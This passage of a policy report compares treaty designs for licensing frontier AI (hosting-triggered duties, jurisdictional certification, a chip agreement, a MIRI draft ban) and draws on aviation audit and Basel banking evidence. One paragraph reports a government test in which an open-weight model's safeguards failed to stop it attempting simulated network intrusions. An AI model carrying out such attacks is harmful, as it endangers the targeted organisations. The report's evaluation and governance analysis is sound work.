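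The state can test the examiner. It could ask a foreign institute to prepare a model with a known dangerous ability hidden in it, and see whether the examiner finds it. It could also send the same model to two examiners. If each misses a given flaw 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time. But two firms that use the same test suite will tend to overlook the same things, so the state should choose examiners with different methods and ask them to explain any disagreement.

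A treaty body could relieve small states of much of this by accrediting examiners for particular tasks, as ICAO now assesses the functions of regional bodies that volunteer. The host would then only need to check that the examiner's accreditation was current and covered the work. But the host would be trusting the treaty body's experts instead of the examiner's, which might not reassure a government that already doubted whether it had a fair say in the treaty.

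The host would still need at least one or two people who could question a report, as ICAO expects of states that belong to an RSOO. The examiners' track records would help these officials less than they help a flag state. A classification society's record is based on thousands of port inspections, while an AI examiner might have judged only ten models, so even a clean record would be weak evidence that its next judgment was right.

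## The case for asking less of some states or barring them from hosting

Building, sharing or hiring a regulator costs money, and most parties to a licensing treaty would spend it without ever receiving an application. One response is to ask each state only for what the activity on its territory requires. Another is to bar frontier development in any state that cannot license it. Both would give states different duties, and a treaty could combine the two approaches.

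### Duties that begin with hosting

A state with no frontier developer and no large data centre has nothing to license. It could join the treaty by prohibiting unlicensed frontier development and reporting large holdings of advanced chips. It would need full licensing capacity only before it issued its first licence. Bank regulators apply a similar principle, called proportionality, when they use simpler versions of the Basel capital rules for small banks.

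The conditions for a licence would stay the same everywhere. The treaty would relax only the date by which a state must be able to judge an application.

A state's wealth is a poor guide to when its duties should begin. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) proposes setting duties by a country's level of development, technological capacity and existing governance, as climate and world trade rules do. This would spare latecomers the heaviest compliance costs. But a foreign company could build a large data centre in a poor country, while some rich countries have none. Hosting is a better trigger because it is more closely tied to the risk.

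States that host no frontier AI development could still help oversee models. Schwab and colleagues note that such a state cannot regulate a model when it is created, but that its market or regional influence may give it some say over how companies deploy models. The treaty could therefore ask every party to report serious incidents to the state that licensed the model.

The trigger has to be an event officials can see long before training starts. Suppose a legislature needs 18 months to pass a licensing law, and the new authority needs another 12 to hire and train its staff. If the state begins when a developer gives a year's notice, it will be ready 18 months late. If it passes the whole law when it joins the treaty and leaves the licensing powers unused until a developer gives notice, only the hiring and training remain, and a year is enough for those. Even 18 months may be optimistic,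 since Brazil's AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years.

A treaty could attach a requirement to each step towards hosting.

| Event | What the state must have by then |
|---|---|
| It joins the treaty | A law that bans unlicensed frontier development, contains licensing powers for later use, and makes data centres report their chips |
| An operator orders enough chips to take a site above 1,000 | A procedure for licensing the operator, and inspectors who can enter the site and check its records |
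| A developer gives notice of a frontier training run, or of a plan to move its headquarters to the state | Its own evaluators, or a signed agreement with a regional body or outside examiner |
| The authority is about to issue its first licence | Confirmation from the treaty body that the authority can assess, refuse and monitor |

The treaty body should make the final decision on whether the authority is ready, because a minister who wanted the project would be tempted to declare the authority ready too early. Until the treaty body agreed, the developer would have to wait or go elsewhere.

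### How a state could be caught unprepared

A state can become a host of AI development without receiving a licence application. For example, a company might open a data centre with 1,000 advanced chips to run existing models for local customers, and a foreign client might start training a new model there without telling anyone. If each chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the site would pass 10²⁴ operations, the threshold Trager and colleagues use as an example, in 23 days. Officials who read the operator's chip report once a year would probably learn of the training too late. At a threshold of 10²⁶, the same site would need more than six years.

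Lowering a threshold as algorithms improve would also bring in data centres that had not changed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a treaty threshold that began at 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ to cover equally capable models. The 1,000-chip site could then cross the threshold in under three months.

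Companies can also start from a model someone else has trained. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with enough chips can retrain them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July 2026 assessment in which the British and American governments' testing bodies examined one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. It completed a simulated intrusion into a company's network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, tested with some safeguards switched off, succeeded in six or seven of ten.

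Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10²³ operations for retraining existing models. The 1,000-chip site could reach that limit in just over two days, so the state would have to license the data centre in advance and require the operator to report what its customers were doing.

A developer could also register its headquarters in a new country within days while training its model elsewhere. The treaty could address this by keeping the previous home state responsible until the treaty body approves the new one.

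The accuracy of chip reports depends on the operators who file them. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 advanced chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 to be relatively easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Even a state with light duties would therefore need someone to check operators' reports against sales records and electricity use.

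### Certifying states and restricting their trade

A government could ignore the treaty and welcome unlicensed developers. To address this, Trager and colleagues propose jurisdictional certification, in which an International AI Organization would certify only states that had adopted the standards and could enforce them. It would probably assess states against a set of defined outcomes, like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which uses eleven.

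Certified states would then stop selling advanced chips to uncertified states and refuse products whose supply chains included AI from those states, much as the United States and the European Union keep out airlines from poorly supervised countries. An uncertified state could still let a developer work on its territory, but the developer would struggle to buy equipment and could not sell in the main markets.

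The import rule would be harder to apply. A customs officer can count the chips in a crate but cannot tell from a car part whether a foreign firm designed it with an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export control systems would have to adapt. At first, most of the pressure on states would probably come from controls on chips.

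Treaty members often hesitate to punish a violator because the state that acts bears the burden while all the others benefit. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Each member would write them into its own law and risk its certificate by dropping them, so enforcement would continue unless governments acted to stop it. The arrangement could still collapse if a few large markets left, because the remaining states would then have less to lose by dropping the restrictions too.

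This condition would also burden the states that the treaty meant to spare. A country with no AI industry would no longer have to evaluate models, but it would need officials who could work out which imports contained AI from uncertified states. The certifying organization could instead publish a list of products that members must refuse, which a small customs service could apply without doing its own research.

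Trager and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence that trade conditions work. A study of international treaties found that those with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. The share of countries that comply with the FATF's recommendations also rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, though nobody knows how much this has reduced money laundering.

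World trade law would probably allow the restrictions. Trager and colleagues point out that its main agreements let governments restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. Common international standards would help show that a restriction was about safety. An uncertified state would have a stronger complaint if it had never been offered a way to qualify.

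### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Restricting chip exports is the simplest way to keep frontier training out of unprepared states, because a country cannot train a large model without chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids its members to supply nuclear material to states that have not accepted international safeguards. Members of the agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a state unless an international agency had found that the state regulated frontier AI properly.

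Belfield would introduce it in four phases:

1. Producers and sellers record every advanced chip in a registry under its own identification number. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, which could verify a chip's location or limit how fast it exchanges data with other chips.
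4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the international agency.

The agreement would need few members at first, because a handful of countries make the chips and the equipment to produce them. Belfield lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He estimates that the restricted chips are less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so the rule would not affect phones or ordinary computers. Stockpiling would not help a state for long, since new generations of chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

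Countries that produce AI chips would have a reason to join a licensing treaty. If they regulated their own developers, they would not want to sell chips to a "compute haven", a state that attracts AI companies with weak rules, as tax havens attract money with low taxes. But the United States, which has the most leverage as the leading supplier of AI chips, has a government that opposes licensing and for now would not support such a treaty.

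The United States has used access to chips to set conditions for other countries before. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes an early 2025 US rule that divided the world into three tiers with different access to advanced chips. The United States withdrew the rule in May 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), so there is little evidence of how governments would have behaved under it.

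Sellers also lose track of many chips after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that US export controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip, detect smuggling through third countries, and stop barred customers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide none of these abilities. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) are more hopeful, and examine methods that governments could introduce in about a year to check where chips are, who uses them and for what.

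Belfield judged in 2024 that chip smuggling was relatively small. Chinese companies have since released models such as Kimi K3 despite export controls, but China has its own chip industry, and a small state cut off from the main suppliers would have fewer alternatives. Remote access is a bigger gap for licensing, because a company in a barred state could rent chips abroad. To close that gap, the country with the data centre would have to refuse developers whose home state could not license them.

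### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that believes superintelligent AI built with present methods could cause human extinction. Their November 2025 draft treaty would bar frontier training in every country, including the United States and China, until researchers had solved the main safety problems, which the team thinks could take decades.

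The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which licensing begins in Trager and colleagues' example. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller ones would need no permission. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

Members would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and either move it to a declared site or declare its existing site. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so clusters small enough to go unmonitored would be of little use for prohibited training. Chip sales would normally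 be allowed to members but not to non-members.

This would greatly reduce what a small state had to know. Its officials would need to find chips, let inspectors in and punish violations, but they would not have to judge whether a frontier model was safe, because nobody could build one. The draft also requires each member to have an agency that polices a ban on some kinds of AI research. Policing that ban may be harder, since officials would have to recognize the banned research.

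Each scheme would give a different result for a mid-sized state that has no regulator and where a developer wants to train a model using 3 × 10²⁵ operations on 20,000 chips.

| Scheme | What happens to the training run | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that begin with hosting | It waits | The state builds, shares or hires licensing capacity |
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | It may go ahead, but certified states refuse to supply chips or buy the products | The state earns a certificate |
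| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | The 20,000 chips do not arrive | The international agency finds that the state complies |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | It is illegal there and in every other member state | The treaty's governing council agrees to a higher limit or an exception |

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They propose building towards it in stages, starting with measures that let governments see more of each other's activities. The chip registers would be useful to a licensing treaty even if governments never agreed to the ban.

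### Who would be excluded, and who would decide

A rule that lets only some states host frontier AI is open to the same complaint that poorer countries have long made about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield accepts that critics could say his agreement unfairly allows some states a dangerous capability and denies it to others. He expects it to annoy large chip importers that lack effective regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

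Most states would lose little in the short term if they were barred from hosting. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Few of the states without a regulator could attract a frontier training run in the next few years. Those that could, such as the UAE, are mostly rich enough to pay for a regulator, so a bar would give them a reason to create one.

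The complaint is stronger when it is about who makes the rules. The United States and China would be the first members of the MIRI draft's governing council. They could veto the technical body's decisions and amend the treaty by agreement between them, while other members could only make recommendations. Council members would also pay the regular budget, which would spare poor states the cost but leave them with little influence. Trager and colleagues would reserve some board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries and others for countries without them, which is fairer and still gives the leading countries a reason to take part.

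### Dependence on other countries' models

A state that cannot train its own models must rely on someone else's, and the supplier's government can cut off its access. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. Access to one model returned on 1 July.

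Supporters of a bar can reply that the treaty should guarantee access to models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees, though not as part of a bar on hosting. The guarantee would have to come from the developer's home government, because the June order overrode the company's commitments to its customers. That government would also have to agree to a notice period and let the treaty body review any exception for national security. Powerful governments will want that exception to be broad, so a guarantee would reduce dependence but not end it.

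A barred state could also run models on its own territory. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can realistically control how they run and deploy models and manage their data, but cannot train models at the pace of the leaders. Open-weight models would help, because a government that has a copy can keep using it after a supplier withdraws.

A strict chip embargo would also keep a barred state from running AI models, because the chips that train models also run them. Scher and colleagues explain that training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Exporters could therefore sell a barred state chips with slow connections, which Belfield also suggests for buyers who could not get unrestricted ones. This would work only while training still needed fast connections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes classifying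 buyers to decide who may receive chips and how many, and the same system could reserve some for hospitals and universities.

### A reason to stay outside the treaty

If an unprepared state can't buy large numbers of chips whether or not it joins, joining would bring it inspections and reporting duties and nothing in return. It might do better to stay outside, buy what chips it could from sellers who had not joined, and offer developers a place without rules.

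One answer is to make staying outside less attractive. Exporters could agree not to sell to a customer that another member had refused, as some existing export control groups do. This would do little if China stayed out and sold its own chips. The MIRI draft includes China and goes much further. It would let members sabotage or destroy a state's equipment as a last resort if there were credible evidence that the state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence. A small country might join out of fear, but its government would have little reason to do more than the minimum.

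A better answer is to reward unprepared states for joining. The treaty could create a category of members that promise not to host frontier development and in return get guaranteed access to models, chips suitable for running them, and help towards a certificate. A government could accept this without admitting that it would never have an AI industry, because it could apply to leave the category at any time.

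Under Belfield's agreement, members could reassess an excluded state once it complied. The monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose would speed up the state's return, because it would not have to build a technical agency first. The treaty could also set a deadline for deciding applications and require reasons for a refusal, so that rivals could not delay a certificate indefinitely.

Certification also has to benefit the states that earn it. Trager and colleagues expect that certification would be necessary for buying advanced chips but probably not sufficient, because exporting countries also consider other factors. A state could then spend years building a regulator and still not receive the chips. The MIRI draft addresses this better by presuming that sales between members will go ahead. A licensing treaty could adopt the same presumption for certified states and make exporters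 justify any refusal, but this would limit the freedom the United States now has to decide who gets its chips.

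## Whether assistance and shared regulators have worked in aviation

Aviation already uses seconded experts, regional regulators and trade restrictions on poorly supervised states, and ICAO has audited national regulators since 1999. Audit scores have risen since comparable figures began, with the largest gains in Africa, where they were lowest. It is harder to show that outside help caused the rise, and the published figures give almost no basis for crediting regional bodies.

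### How ICAO scores a state

ICAO's auditors work through a standard list of "protocol questions", which contained 790 questions between 2022 and 2024. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, each question tests one of the eight critical elements in one of eight subjects, such as personnel licensing, airworthiness or accident investigation. The state must supply the evidence, and if it can't, the auditors record a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". The state's effective implementation score is the percentage of applicable questions marked satisfactory.

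Suppose that 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a state because it builds no aircraft, and that the auditors mark 455 of the other 700 as satisfactory. The state scores 455/700, or 65 percent. If it then corrects 35 faults and ICAO confirms the corrections, its score rises to 490/700, or 70 percent.

A state with good laws and guidance can have a much higher overall score than its regulator's work in practice would earn. Suppose 450 of the 700 questions concern laws, organization, staff and guidance, and the state passes 330 of them, or 73 percent. The other 250 concern licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems, and it passes 125, or 50 percent. Its overall score is 65 percent. ICAO therefore calculates a separate implementation score from those last three critical elements.

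The formula also gives every question the same weight, so an outdated procedure for amending regulations lowers a state's score as much as a failure to inspect an airline. ICAO partly corrects for this with another score, based only on the "priority" questions that matter most for safety in the air. Whatever a state's score, ICAO auditors can raise a significant safety concern, a warning that a licence holder poses an immediate risk to flying. In 2016 the Kyrgyz Republic had two such concerns and a score of about 65 percent, close to the world average of 64.74 percent that Radu (2017) reported for that year in *SANIS/1 Safety Stream*.

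Some audit scores are old. ICAO, which has 193 member states, carried out only 20 audit activities in 2025, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). At that pace it would reach each state about once a decade, and some of these activities are narrower than a full audit. The official who now runs the programme sees a need to explore time limits for old results. ICAO also postponed ten activities between 2022 and 2024 at states' request.

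### How far scores have risen

ICAO has no single series of audit scores that goes back to 1999. The first audits covered only personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, and ICAO added other subjects in 2005. It also recalculates scores whenever it revises the audit questions. For years it published results only with the state's consent, and the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) could find current results online for just 28 of the 190 members.

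The world average rose from 60.17 percent in 2011 to 64.74 in 2016, according to Radu's figures. ICAO's later series, which covers 159 states, rises from 62.47 in 2014 to 68.67 at the end of 2024. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* puts the 2025 average at 69. At the later series' growth rate of about 0.6 points a year, the average would take another fifty years to reach 100. The later series probably overstates how well the world's regulators perform, because it leaves out the states ICAO has never audited, including Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen.

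Between 2014 and 2024, states improved their institutions more than they improved their use of them. The average score on the first five critical elements, which cover laws, organization, staff and guidance, rose by 9.6 points, while the average for the last three rose by 3.7 points. The largest gain, 14.7 points, was in qualified technical staff, the element that training projects address most directly, but that score started so low that it is still only 63 percent. The weakest element, resolving known safety problems, rose only from 55 to 57 percent.

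ICAO's report gives these figures by region but no overall regional averages, so the averages in the table are simple means of the eight elements. The same method comes within a point of ICAO's official world average in both years.

| ICAO region | Average, 2014 | Average, 2024 | Primary legislation, 2024 | Resolution of safety issues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 72 | 77 | 85 | 70 |
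| Middle East | 65 | 75 | 84 | 61 |
| South America | 70 | 73 | 78 | 64 |
| North America, Central America and Caribbean | 67 | 66 | 75 | 57 |
| Asia and Pacific | 61 | 66 | 69 | 57 |
| Western and Central Africa | 44 | 63 | 83 | 36 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 42 | 61 | 74 | 38 |

For Asia and the Pacific, FBC News reports an official average of 66.6, from Fiji's aviation authority, which is close to the table's figure.

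The two African regions gained 19 points each, far more than any other region. Western and Central Africa now scores higher than South America on ICAO's measure of aviation law, but it passes barely a third of the questions on resolving safety problems. A parliament can adopt a model law in one session, while resolving a safety problem requires an official to make an airline change what it does, and that airline may be government-owned.

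Gains can also be lost. ICAO compared successive audits of the same states over ten years. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO takes the average net rise of about 5 points as a sign that auditing works, but 44 percent of the repeat audits ended with a lower score. Some of those falls may come from tougher or revised questions, and others from trained inspectors leaving and laws going out of date.

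Validation missions give a more favorable picture than repeat audits, because they check the faults a state says it has corrected. Nigeria scored 70.12 percent in a 2023 audit and 91.45 percent after a validation mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The country may have fixed a great deal, but a full audit could also find new faults.

### Comparing members of regional bodies with other states

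A fair test of regional safety oversight organizations (RSOOs) would compare members with similar states that did not join. Suppose members' average score rose from 50 to 65 after they joined, while the average for similar non-members rose from 50 to 62 over the same years. RSOO membership could then explain at most 3 of the 15 points.

ICAO's regional averages do not separate RSOO members from non-members, though anyone can look up a state's latest score in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* viewer. Comparing only the latest scores of members and non-members could make a useful RSOO look harmful, because states often join one when they are short of inspectors.

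Scores from before states joined a regional body are also scarce. The Pacific, East African and Caribbean bodies all existed by 2008, but ICAO's comparable series starts in 2014. ICAO has never audited Kiribati or Tuvalu, two of the Pacific body's members, so they have no scores. Radu's slides list five African RSOOs, which leaves few states on the continent outside one to serve as a comparison group.

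The regional figures are only a crude guide to whether RSOOs help. Africa's RSOOs operate in the two regions that improved most. But the region that includes the Caribbean and Central America has three shared bodies, and its average fell by a point. Having an RSOO in a region is evidently not enough to raise scores, although this region's average also includes the United States, Canada and Mexico, which belong to none of the three.

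Nigeria is the most favourable individual case. Its aviation authority thanked BAGASOO, a West African RSOO, for providing experts before and during the 2026 mission, which is the kind of help RSOOs exist to give, according to Okeke-Korieocha, an aviation reporter at the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay. But Nigeria was already a member of BAGASOO when it scored 70 percent in 2023, so membership alone cannot explain the improvement. Nigeria also drew up its own plan of corrections, which ICAO approved, and is far larger than most RSOO members.

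### What the 2017 forum concluded

At the 2017 forum in Swaziland, governments and regional bodies discussed why RSOOs so often disappointed. The resulting strategy identifies "sustainable funding and adequate empowerment" as the two most important needs. An RSOO had to be able to pay its staff every year, and its members had to give it enough authority to work on their behalf.

The forum also supported a review of every RSOO against five criteria: relevance, effectiveness, efficiency, sustainability and adaptability. Reviewers would ask, for example, whether members had formally delegated any authority to the RSOO, and whether it duplicated work its members or ICAO already did. African ministers backed the strategy, and ICAO's *Update on the Global RSOO Forum* (2017) records that a steering committee approved a separate study of Africa's RSOOs that June.

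In December 2017 Catalin Radu, a deputy director at ICAO, told a symposium in Montreal that "most RSOOs have been ineffective" in giving states the support they were set up to provide. The quotation comes from a copy of his slides on a document-sharing website. The copy is probably genuine, because ICAO hosts slides from the March forum that contain other passages from it almost word for word, including a call to rethink the principles of safety oversight, and ICAO's *Forum on Regional Safety Oversight Organizations (RSOOs) for Global Aviation Safety* lists Radu as a speaker.

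Radu's remark still needs some caution. He gave no figures, and he was arguing for GASOS, ICAO's plan to assess and recognize regional bodies, which would look more necessary if the existing ones were failing. In the same month, ICAO told South American governments that RSOOs were "a very effective mechanism" for states to pool their resources. Both statements may be true, since pooling can be a sound idea that most regions have carried out badly.

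Radu's classification suggests one reason. Of the ten formally established RSOOs he used as examples, six only advised and coordinated, including BAGASOO and the East African, Caribbean and Pacific bodies. Two gave operational help, such as inspections. Only the European Union's agency and the Interstate Aviation Committee, which serves former Soviet states, could issue certificates. He listed the Eastern Caribbean's shared civil aviation authority separately but placed it at the same level as these two. The charge of ineffectiveness therefore applies mainly to organizations whose members had given them little authority. It is weak evidence against a regional AI regulator that could inspect data centres and test models, but a strong warning about one that could only advise.

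Progress since the forum has been slow. ICAO piloted its assessments on the Central American, West African and Pacific bodies before the pandemic. In October 2024 it completed the first assessment under the revised programme, reviewing only the East African agency's general management and airworthiness. Another African body was due for assessment by the end of 2026, and the Pacific body may follow in 2027. The programme for a new global forum in Guyana in September 2026 again included governance, delegation and the best use of resources. ICAO has also asked states to answer a survey about how well RSOOs perform, according to a copy of its letter, so it was still collecting basic evidence.

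### Help and pressure

The United States and the European Union created their own schemes to deal with weak aviation regulators rather than rely on ICAO alone. Ratajczyk (2014), in *Regional aviation safety organisations*, summarizes a common view among lawyers that the two did so because ICAO writes standards well but struggles to get states to follow and enforce them.

The US programme, which began in 1992, assesses a country's aviation authority against ICAO's standards. If the authority fails, the country's airlines may keep their existing American routes but cannot add new ones, and US airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own codes. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban a single airline or every airline that a state supervises. Both schemes hurt airlines, which then have a reason to lobby their government for a better regulator.

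The effects of this pressure and of help are hard to separate because the weakest regulators tend to receive both. An ideal study would compare similar states that received only help, only pressure, both or neither, and individual cases offer a rougher substitute.

India was under pressure to improve its aviation regulator and could pay for the improvements itself. The United States downgraded the regulator in January 2014, partly because it had too few full-time inspectors. India recruited more, and the United States restored its rating in April 2015. India could hire from its large pool of pilots and engineers, so foreign trainers were not the main remedy.

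The Kyrgyz Republic needed more than pressure to improve its aviation oversight. The European ban on its airlines was ten years old when ICAO found the two significant safety concerns, and the country resolved them only after ICAO's training project began. The ban did not change, so it cannot explain the timing of the improvement. However, ICAO's findings were a new source of pressure, and the ban may have made the government more willing to accept help. The ban also stayed in place for years after the improvement, so a state can't count on a quick reward.

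Thailand had both outside pressure and foreign help. ICAO raised a significant safety concern about its regulator in 2015, and the United States downgraded it later that year. Thailand then hired British advisers to help recertify its airlines. ICAO removed the concern in 2017, but the United States did not restore its rating until 2025. The pressure seems to have led the government to buy help it could have bought earlier.

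These cases suggest that pressure is enough for a state that can hire competent people, while a poorer state also needs someone to train its staff. But three well-known cases don't prove this, and a comparison would have to include states that faced a ban and did little about it. Neither scheme puts much pressure on a state whose airlines don't want to fly to America or Europe.

Pressure can also come from a single disagreement over a standard. ICAO once set the maximum age for airline pilots at sixty. France applied the limit strictly and, according to Ratajczyk, sometimes barred British airline flights with older pilots at the controls from its airspace. A state may notify ICAO that it does not follow a standard, but other states do not have to accept the result.

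The African gains could have several causes. ICAO has run a special safety plan for the continent, donors and regional bodies have been active there, and the EU has banned airlines from several African states. These regions also had the most room to improve. The figures cannot show how many of the 19 points came from each.

### Whether higher scores mean fewer accidents

Scores matter only if better oversight makes flying safer. ICAO's report compares the number of fatal accidents since 1975 with the number expected if the accident rate had stayed at its 1975–1999 low while traffic grew. The actual number has fallen far below the projection. But ICAO credits this to its audits "together with other contributing factors", including better technology. Modern aircraft would have made flying safer even in countries with poor regulators, so the comparison cannot show how much the audits contributed.

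Yearly accident figures vary too much to show whether assistance and shared regulators have worked. ICAO (2025) counted 66 accidents on scheduled commercial flights worldwide in 2023 and 95 in 2024, an increase from 1.87 to 2.56 per million departures. The average audit score can't have changed enough in one year to explain that increase. In 2025 the rate of fatal accidents fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures, while deaths rose from 296 to 387. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that 260 of the 387 deaths came from the crash of an Air India flight at Ahmedabad.

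Accident counts are even less useful for judging a regulator in a single country. If its airlines make 50,000 departures a year, at the 2024 world rate they would have about 0.13 accidents a year, or one every eight years. If a better regulator halved the rate, they would have one every sixteen years. Over a decade the expected number of accidents would fall from 1.3 to 0.6, a difference that chance could easily reverse.

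Pooling data from many countries would help, but the comparison would have to allow for terrain, weather, traffic and aircraft age, and link each accident to the regulator that supervised the airline. According to Radu's slides, every region's accident rate in 2016 was less than double the world rate, although Africa's audit scores were far below Europe's at the time. One possible reason is that foreign airlines, which other states supervise, carry much of the traffic where local regulators are weak.

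The connection between overall scores and accident rates is also likely to be loose because the score includes functions such as accident investigation, which can prevent later accidents but not the one under investigation. ICAO's priority questions probably predict danger better than the overall score does. The case that oversight prevents accidents therefore rests mostly on how inspections and other checks work. For example, an inspector who grounds an aircraft with a cracked wing can prevent an accident even if the effect doesn't show up in a national average.

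### What carries over to AI

A treaty body could audit AI regulators in much the same way, with published questions and scores. It should score the quality of a state's laws separately from its record of applying them, because in aviation the laws improved much faster than their application. It should also issue a warning about any licence holder that is dangerous now, since an average score can hide one.

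States that adopted another country's aviation regulations did better on legislation, but ICAO found that 35 percent of them had no full process for updating those rules when ICAO's standards changed. AI licensing criteria would probably change more often than aviation standards, so a copied statute would go out of date sooner.

ICAO's audit questions depend on settled standards, which AI still lacks. An auditor of AI licensing could check that an authority employs model evaluators, but could not judge whether their tests are good enough until the parties agreed on what makes a good test.

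The history of aviation treaties also suggests a trade-off between binding standards and wide membership. Ratajczyk explains that the Paris Convention of 1919 made its technical annexes binding, and that several important states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, stayed out. The Chicago Convention of 1944 lets a state notify ICAO that its practice differs from a standard, and nearly every state has joined. An AI treaty that let states opt out of standards in this way might attract more members, but a state could then exempt itself from the criteria that mattered most. The treaty could allow opt-outs only on minor criteria, such as the format of reports, and not on dangerous-capability tests.

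Aviation also has many similar cases. ICAO has audited 187 states, most of which have airlines to inspect every week. A typical AI authority might have no applicants, so an auditor who followed ICAO's method would mark the questions about licensing and surveillance "not applicable". If an AI audit had 200 questions, 120 on laws, staff and organization and 80 on handling actual licences, a state with no applicants that passed 96 of the 120 would score 80 percent. The other 80 questions would start to apply when its first developer arrived. If the state passed 20 of them, its score would fall to 116 out of 200, or 58 percent. The earlier score would have overstated the state's capacity just before its first licensing decision.

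The treaty body could reduce this problem by sending the authority a realistic application with planted faults. It could then score the questions about licensing on how many faults the authority found and whether it would have refused the licence. Such exercises could also replace some of the evidence that aviation gets from accidents. Auditors could learn very little from a rare AI catastrophe about which of 190 regulators were good, and governments would not want to wait for one.

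The third difference is **the size of the trained workforce**. Aviation authorities can recruit from airlines, air forces and maintenance companies in almost every country, yet after a decade of training, qualified staff is still one of their three weakest elements. ICAO itself relies on people lent by governments, and more than 110 auditors took its latest training. An AI treaty body would need auditors too, and at first would have to borrow them from the few public institutes that would also supply trainers and examiners.

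## What happened when emerging markets adopted the Basel banking rules

Poorer countries have adopted technical banking rules with much less outside checking than ICAO gives aviation. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members are mostly regulators from the largest financial centres, writes the Basel standards on capital and supervision for banks that operate across borders. Countries outside the Committee have no duty to adopt the standards, but many have. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) reports that regulators in more than 120 countries were applying the first version by 2005.

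### From a fixed percentage to the bank's own model

Capital is mainly shareholders' money, and it absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. Basel I (1988) required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets, which a bank calculates by multiplying each loan by a weight for its type and adding up the results. Nearly every loan to a private company had a weight of 100 percent, so a $10 million loan needed $800,000 of capital. A supervisor could check the calculation from a list of the bank's loans.

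Basel I required the same capital for a loan to a strong company as for a loan to a failing one, and banks learned to exploit this. Basel II (2004) kept the 8 percent minimum but offered several ways to set a loan's risk weight. Under its standardized approach, the weight depends on a rating from an outside credit rating agency. For a $10 million loan, the bank needs $160,000 of capital if the company is rated AA, $1.2 million if it is rated below BB−, and $800,000 if it has no rating. The supervisor has to decide which agencies to recognize and check that banks use the ratings properly.

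Basel II also lets a bank, with its supervisor's permission, use its own model to help calculate how much capital it must hold against a loan. In the simpler version, the bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default within a year, the supervisor supplies the other inputs, and a fixed formula gives the capital requirement. With the standard inputs, a $10 million corporate loan with a 1 percent chance of default requires about $739,000 of capital. If the bank's model puts the chance at 0.25 percent, the requirement falls to about $396,000.

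The supervisor therefore has to judge whether the bank's estimate is honest and competent. Suppose the bank has 200 similar borrowers and the true chance of default is 1 percent. If defaults are independent, there is a 13 percent chance that none of the 200 defaults in a given year, so a year without defaults is only weak evidence for a lower estimate.

| Method | Who judges the risk | Capital for a $10 million company loan | The supervisor's task |
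|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | The Basel Committee, by type of loan | $800,000 | Check that the bank has classified the loan correctly |
| Basel II, standardized approach | A credit rating agency | $160,000 to $1.2 million, or $800,000 if unrated | Recognize agencies and check how banks use their ratings |
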